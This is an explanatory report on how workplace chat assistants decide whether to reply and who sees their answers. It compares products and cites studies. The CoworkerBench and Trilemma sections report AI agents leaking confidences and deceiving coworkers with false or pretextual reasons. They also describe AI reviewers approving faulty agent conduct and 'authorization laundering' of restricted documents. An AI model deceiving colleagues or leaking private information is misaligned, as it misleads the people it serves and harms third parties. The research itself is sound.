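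The equivalent in a chat channel would be a one-line offer in the thread to summarize an old troubleshooting article the assistant has found about this error. Glean makes its offer only to the asker, but everyone in the channel could see this one. It would take less time to read than a full answer, and the colleague who worked on the migration could object on seeing the article's title. The line would need to state that the problem is still unsolved, or colleagues might leave it to the assistant, as Team Agent's user described.

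### Waiting, batching and mention-only settings

A company that finds its assistant intrusive can have it wait, combine its messages or speak only when someone mentions it.

If the assistant waits five minutes before answering a question in the channel, colleagues get the first chance to reply, and the assistant can stay silent if they do. This preserves help from colleagues better than an instant answer does. But the engineer who asked might deploy again in that time, so waiting suits questions that aren't urgent.

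Batching goes further by collecting several messages into one. The closest feature in Claude Tag is a scheduled post, which channel members can set up. Ten separate answers at half a minute each would take five minutes to read and interrupt the reader ten times, while a daily list might take two minutes and interrupt them once. None of the experiments described here tested this. A daily list would reach the engineer's colleague too late to stop the second deployment, but she could have the old article corrected before the next person asked. The assistant could still answer the asker immediately, so batching works best for telling everyone else.

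Mention-only settings prevent unsolicited replies. In Horvitz's terms, a mention removes doubt about whether the person wants the assistant's help, but not about whether the answer is right. Colleagues can still see and correct a public reply to a mention, so this setting reduces interruptions without preventing correction.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Best practices for using @Claude* recommended starting with Claude's default behavior, which was to respond in a channel only when someone tagged it, unless people had told it to do more. By August, Claude was also replying unprompted, and Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) announced that it would consider the whole channel's context, not each message alone, before deciding whether to speak. Anthropic claims that this made Claude "roughly 30% better" at the decision, but doesn't explain how it measured the improvement.

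Anthropic grades Claude's choices partly on whether a person would be better placed to respond. That is the right test for the engineer's question, but Claude could pass only if it knew who had worked on the migration. According to Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds*, Claude also stops replying unprompted in channels where it has nothing useful to do, until someone mentions Claude there. This reduces noise, but it would not stop Claude from replying in a channel full of questions that it answers confidently and wrongly.

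The drawback of mention-only settings is that people don't always know when to ask. In an example from Anthropic, one engineer has a theory about a bug and another has the evidence, but neither has time to investigate or thinks to tag Claude. An assistant that reads both messages can connect them. OpenClaw's *ambient room events* describes a similar choice in another chat agent, where administrators must turn off the mention requirement for a room before the agent will follow everything said there.

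Several of Team Agent's users wanted an assistant to earn the freedom to act unprompted. One suggested that a team should first learn to trust the assistant's replies to requests, and another's team started it on low-stakes tasks, as they would a new hire. A company could follow this advice by having the assistant reply only when mentioned, then allowing unprompted replies on subjects where it has a good record. The team can judge that record only if it has seen the answers, which is a reason to keep them visible to the whole team during the trial, even if some later become private.

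## Can an assistant judge who should see an answer?

When an assistant answers in a channel, people who cannot open all the documents the asker can may see the answer. Choosing between an open and a private reply therefore also affects which documents the assistant can use.

### Three people and four documents

An assistant's permission scope is the set of documents and messages it may draw on for a given answer. A private reply can draw on everything the asker may read, but an open reply should draw only on what every member of the channel may read. Otherwise, the open reply could reveal the contents of a restricted document to people without access.

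Suppose the channel has three members: the engineer who asked about the 500 error, the colleague who worked on the migration, and a contractor. Four documents are relevant, and this time the engineer can read the migration notes.

| Document | Engineer | Colleague | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old troubleshooting article | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Migration notes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Review of a failed deployment, naming who caused it | No | Yes | No |
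| The engineer's messages with a manager | Yes | No | No |

A private reply to the engineer can use the article, the migration notes and the messages, but an open reply can use only the article, because it is the only document all three members can read. In general, if R(i) is the set of documents that member i may read, the scope of an open reply is R(1) ∩ R(2) ∩ … ∩ R(n). Since the asker is one of the n members, this scope is never larger than that of a private reply, and adding a member can shrink it but never enlarge it.

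In this example the private reply could be right, because the migration notes explain what the error now means. The open reply would repeat the outdated advice, but the colleague would see it and could correct it. If the contractor had asked, both replies would rely on the old article, and colleagues could correct only the open one.

The set of documents that everyone in a channel can read can shrink quickly as the channel grows. If each of 40 members had an independent 95% chance of being able to read a document, there would be only a 13% chance that all 40 could read it. Companies usually grant access by team, so members' permissions overlap much more than this, but adding one contractor can still remove most of a team's documents from the set.

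People who aren't in a channel today may also read an answer posted there. SuprSend, whose Slack agent answers questions about customer messaging, warns in its documentation that people can search and export channels, and that companies often share them with more people than those who asked the questions.

### Glean's fixed scope

Glean's Public Mode, its setting for open replies, uses only material that people have shared broadly, such as messages in public Slack channels and Google Drive files that anyone in the organisation can find and open. It excludes files that people can open only with a link, and it doesn't work out what the members of each channel can all see. Glean's *Your AI coworker in Slack with context across every system* describes Public Mode as replying "as the organization", so a manager and a new hire get the same answer.

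This protects people who join the channel later, but it leaves out more than the overlap would. Glean won't use notes shared with the engineering department in an open reply, even if everyone in the channel belongs to that department and can read them. By default, it also leaves out some tools because they are likely to hold sensitive or restricted data, including PagerDuty, which many engineering teams use to manage incidents. An open answer about a failed deployment could therefore lack the most recent evidence.

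Glean gives the example of someone asking about the status of a migration project. An answer posted openly can use project documents, tickets and public discussions, but not private channels about how the migration affects particular customers. The answer could correctly report that the project is on schedule but omit that the migration is causing trouble for a customer.

Glean also promises to use the current version of a policy rather than an older one. It can do this in an open reply only if people have shared the new version as widely as the old one. Teams often write up recent changes for themselves first, so limiting open replies to widely shared documents may exclude new information more often than old.

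The company claims that its design "prevents this entirely", referring to leaks such as a private pay document appearing in a public channel. But its documentation shows that this depends on how customers set it up. By default, open replies can draw on everything connected from some sources, including Amazon's S3 file storage. They can also draw on a document that someone has mistakenly shared with the whole organisation.

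### Claude Tag's channel access

In Claude Tag, an administrator decides what Claude can access in each channel, and Claude has the same access whoever asks. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) acknowledges that someone who can't open a code repository can therefore ask Claude to read it in a channel where Claude has access to it.

In the example, if an administrator connects the migration notes, Claude can give a correct open answer, but the contractor can also learn what is in the notes. The administrator could instead limit Claude to what the least-privileged member may read, an option Anthropic describes, but Claude would then have only the old article to work from. In the same announcement, Anthropic reports that the teams that get the most out of Claude give it generous access from the start. Doing so makes answers more complete but also makes more leaks possible.

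The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, calls the repository problem "authorization laundering" and recommends checking the requester's own permissions. This would stop the contractor from asking Claude to read the notes, but the contractor could still read Claude's reply when the engineer asks. The group lists that as a separate risk. In June 2026 Anthropic said it planned to add checks on the requester.

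Since then, Anthropic has also let Claude use personal connectors, the links to a user's own accounts such as email or a calendar, for requests in a channel. In July, Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works* still limited them to direct messages. The asker must agree in a prompt that only they can see, and can choose to review every result before Claude posts it or only results that an automatic check flags as sensitive. The check looks for information such as pay, health details, security incidents and unfinished projects, so it might well flag the migration notes. Anthropic calls the check "a screen, not a guarantee", and it doesn't consider whether other channel members have the same access as the asker.

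Claude doesn't use personal connectors for work it starts itself, so an unsolicited open reply can't draw on them.

Letting the asker review an answer helps only if they notice any sensitive information in it. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, gave 300 people a communication task, such as updating their team on Slack. Participants wrote their own message, then compared it with an AI agent's draft that revealed something sensitive, such as their financial hardship. Almost half preferred the agent's draft or liked both. The rate of harmful disclosure was 15.7% in participants' own messages. It would have risen to 38.4% if those who preferred the agent's draft had sent it, and to 55.0% if those who liked both had sent it too.

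The study used older models, and the researchers deliberately chose drafts that leaked. They also didn't mention privacy until after the comparison, whereas Claude's review prompt at least reminds people that others will read the result. But the study tested whether people notice a leak, and better models don't make people more attentive.

### The unfinished poster

An assistant may be wrong to share a document even if every reader has permission to open it. Qadri and colleagues interviewed a user of Team Agent who had left an unfinished poster in the team's folder. When a teammate asked in the chat how it was going, the user replied that it was looking good and they couldn't wait to show everyone. Team Agent then posted a link to the poster, and the user recalled thinking, "No, no, no. It's not ready."

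Since the poster was in the team's folder, a permission check would probably have approved the link for everyone in the chat. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain why posting the link was still wrong. Under this theory, sharing information is appropriate only if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. Those norms depend on who is sharing the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms people shared it. A team folder lets colleagues find a draft if they need it, but the person who made the draft normally decides when to present it.

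If Team Agent had sent the link privately, the teammate who asked would still have seen the poster too early, and its maker might never have found out. A private reply protects the asker from the rest of the channel, but not a third person whose information is in the answer.

Team Agent's users could add "#NoAgent" to a message, document or bug to stop the agent from reading it. The tag would have protected the poster only if its maker had foreseen the problem. The developers had also stopped Team Agent from using anything it learned in direct messages when it worked in a group chat. One participant found this too strict and pointed out that a good human program manager learns things in private and uses them tactfully in a group without repeating them.

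Another participant worried about the opposite problem on teams where one agent shared its memory across several chats. Something the agent learned in a 20-person chat could appear in one with 1,500 people. But any rule to prevent this would be hard to write. A third participant said that even engineers sometimes couldn't tell which information to share broadly and which to keep within the team.

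### Discretion in CoworkerBench

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents have this kind of judgement. An agent spends a simulated working day in one of 60 occupations, with email, chat, a calendar and files. AI models play 482 coworkers across 100 tasks. The work is technically easy, such as updating a schedule, and the hard part is knowing whose approval the agent needs or what it may tell a customer. Another AI model then grades the agent on 566 checks, each covering one thing it must or must not do.

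The researchers tested eleven models, most of them at two levels of reasoning effort, and ran each of the 20 configurations three times on every task. The best configuration, OpenAI's Astra 6.2 at its highest effort, passed every check in 68.2% of runs, but it did so in all three runs on only half of the tasks. On average, the models passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 61.3% of the checks that required discretion and fairness towards other people.

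An AI model also read the failed runs and classified what had gone wrong. It counted 1,117 leaks, in five groups:

| What the agent did | Failed checks |
|---|---|
| Let a secret slip while declining to share it | 333 |
| Gave private details to people who should not have had them | 315 |
| Drew public attention to a colleague's mistake | 244 |
| Singled someone out in front of the team | 127 |
| Told outsiders about an internal disagreement | 98 |

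These are totals from nearly 6,000 runs, and many tasks gave the agent no secret to leak, so the table doesn't show how often an agent leaks when it could. The 36 checks on keeping confidences are a better guide. The three strongest configurations failed 31.4% of these checks, compared with 8.3% of all other checks. The three weakest failed 48.2%, compared with 28.2% of the others.

The rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development. Professionals who did some of the same workdays also found discretion difficult, scoring about as well on it as the average model, although they were new to the simulated company and its clock ran at eight times normal speed.

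Better models may not solve the problem quickly. Models' scores on a general index of AI capability correlated strongly with their results on other checks (0.87), but only weakly with whether they kept confidences (0.30). Raising a model's reasoning effort reduced unfinished work by 38% but leaks by only 2%, which could be due to chance.

It can also be hard to say whether an agent has broken a confidence. Human reviewers agreed with each other on 78.8% of their judgements about confidences, compared with 91.3% on other checks.

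The 244 cases in which an agent publicly exposed a colleague's mistake complicate the argument for open replies. In these cases, the agent used a team channel or reply-all to raise an apparent error before anyone had dealt with it privately. When an assistant openly corrects a person's wrong answer in a channel, it helps everyone who read the answer but can embarrass the person. When the colleague corrects the assistant's advice about the 500 error, she embarrasses nobody. An open default is therefore easier to defend for assistant answers that people may need to correct than for the assistant's corrections of people.

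### Honesty, confidentiality and finishing the task

An assistant that knows a secret may mislead people rather than reveal it. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated a company's Slack workspace in which four employees let personal AI agents decide who would work on two tasks. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, had each told colleagues in private messages that they wanted to avoid Bob because of repeated harassment, but one of them had to work with him. Their agents could read these messages, and another employee's agent kept asking them for concrete reasons for their choices.

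An agent that tried to keep its employee away from Bob could give the real reason and break a confidence, make up another reason, or refuse to explain and risk leaving the work unassigned. It could also give in and accept the task with Bob. The researchers ruled out other options, such as handing the decision to someone else.

The study tested nine models, and its main analysis covers seven with publicly available weights. In ten runs per model, 135 of the 140 agents acting for Alice or Carol tried to avoid Bob. Of these, 107 were deceptive, with 41 making false claims and 66 presenting a true consideration as if it were the real reason. Only 16 of the 70 runs ended with both tasks properly staffed.

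Those agents had instructions not to reveal or hint at anything their employee had shared privately. The researchers also tested agents with no such instruction and with a stronger one.

| Confidentiality instruction | Agents that revealed the wish to avoid Bob | Agents that did not deceive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 38% |
| Medium | 29% | 20% |
| Strong | 1% | 21% |

A strong, specific instruction prevented nearly all leaks of this secret, but agents with any confidentiality instruction deceived more often than agents without one. Adding an instruction never to lie didn't reduce false claims in a test with five of the models.

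With the medium instruction, agents that leaked information usually did so by implication. They called the pairing on a task a "hard constraint" without giving details, often in a channel that Bob read. Before posting, they tended to check whether the message named Bob or an incident, but not what a reader could work out from it.

These results come from one scenario that the researchers designed to force a conflict, so the percentages don't show how often workplace assistants deceive people. But they suggest that restricting what an assistant reads before an open reply is safer than letting it read everything and telling it to be discreet. An assistant that has never seen the migration notes can't invent a cover story for advice that came from them, though it can still repeat bad advice.

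### Routing general and personal questions

A simple rule is to answer general questions openly and personal ones privately. According to Leena AI's *Group Chat Agent for Slack*, the assistant it sells for tasks such as human resources and IT support does this when someone mentions it in a channel. It answers a question about leave policy in the channel. If someone asks about their own leave balance, it posts a short notice in the channel that the answer is specific to that person and sends them the full answer in a direct message.

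This rule works well for clear cases. The engineer's question is about a service, not a person, so the assistant would correctly answer it in the channel. But Leena AI also uses direct messages when a question needs several rounds of discussion. Diagnosing a failed deployment could easily take several rounds, and colleagues are most likely to have something to add in those exchanges, so length is a poor reason to make a conversation private.

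Leena AI limits answers from company documents to what the asker may read, but doesn't describe a check on what the rest of the channel may read. If it has no such check, a general answer to the engineer in the channel could reveal the migration notes to the contractor. A router therefore has to consider the permissions on the sources as well as the topic of the question. Leena AI says it couldn't release the feature until the routing was right, but gives no error rates.

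If a reply would contain personal identifiers such as a phone number, SuprSend's agent posts a summary in the channel and sends the identifiers to the asker in a direct message. Colleagues can still check the summary. Software can recognise phone numbers fairly reliably, but it would have had no such pattern to look for in the unfinished poster.

A notice in the channel that the assistant has replied privately can also hint at restricted information. Suppose someone asks whether the Lisbon office will be open in March, and a restricted plan shows that it will close in February. An assistant limited to open documents would wrongly answer yes. If it read the plan and posted "I've sent you the details privately", everyone in the channel could guess that something was happening to the office. For the 500 error, a similar notice would do little harm and might prompt the colleague to speak up.

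A company could have a second AI review each routing decision, but the reviewer may make the same mistakes. Barres and colleagues asked five models whether agents had handled their workdays well, without showing them the checks used to grade the agents. Four of the five objected to fewer than half of the failed runs. They missed some of the mistakes, but in 39% of the cases they let pass, they described what the agent had done wrong and approved of it.

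Databricks lets people change the visibility of its assistant's replies for each channel, so it doesn't need a router. Replies are public by default. A fixed setting will be wrong for some answers, but people can at least know before they ask who will see the reply.

### Leaks and needlessly private answers

A router can post an answer where it doesn't belong or needlessly keep it private, and people are much more likely to notice the first mistake. The poster's maker saw Team Agent's link and knew at once that it should not have been there. But if the assistant needlessly answers the engineer in private, the engineer has an answer and no reason to complain, and the colleague doesn't know what she missed.

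Suppose a router handles 1,000 answers, of which 900 belong in the channel and 100 should be private. If it misroutes 10% of each group, it posts ten private answers in the channel and sends 90 privately that colleagues should have seen. The company might hear about eight of the ten exposed answers and none of the 90 hidden ones, so it makes the router more cautious. That change halves the number of exposed answers to five but doubles the number of hidden ones to 180.

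This could be worthwhile. If 10% of the assistant's answers are wrong and colleagues would have corrected 26% of the wrong ones they saw, hiding 90 more answers prevents five leaks and loses about two corrections. But the company still hears only about leaks, so it may go on to make every answer private. That would prevent the last five leaks and lose about 19 more corrections, yet the company would see the two changes as equally successful because each prevented five leaks.

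Companies also overlook some leaks. The person whose secret gets out may not be in the channel, and a hint is harder to spot than a name. An assistant can also leak in a private reply, by telling the asker something about a third person, and nobody else can object. A count of complaints will therefore underestimate both leaks and needless privacy, but needless privacy far more.

Complaints don't always lead companies to make replies private. Glean's general assistant has moved from private replies to open ones by default, with a narrow permission scope to limit leaks. A company that does use a router could measure how often the router hides answers that colleagues could have seen and corrected. Software could list the private replies whose sources everyone in the channel was allowed to read, and people who know the subject could check a sample for anything that should have stayed private.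 The rest of the sample would give a rough estimate.
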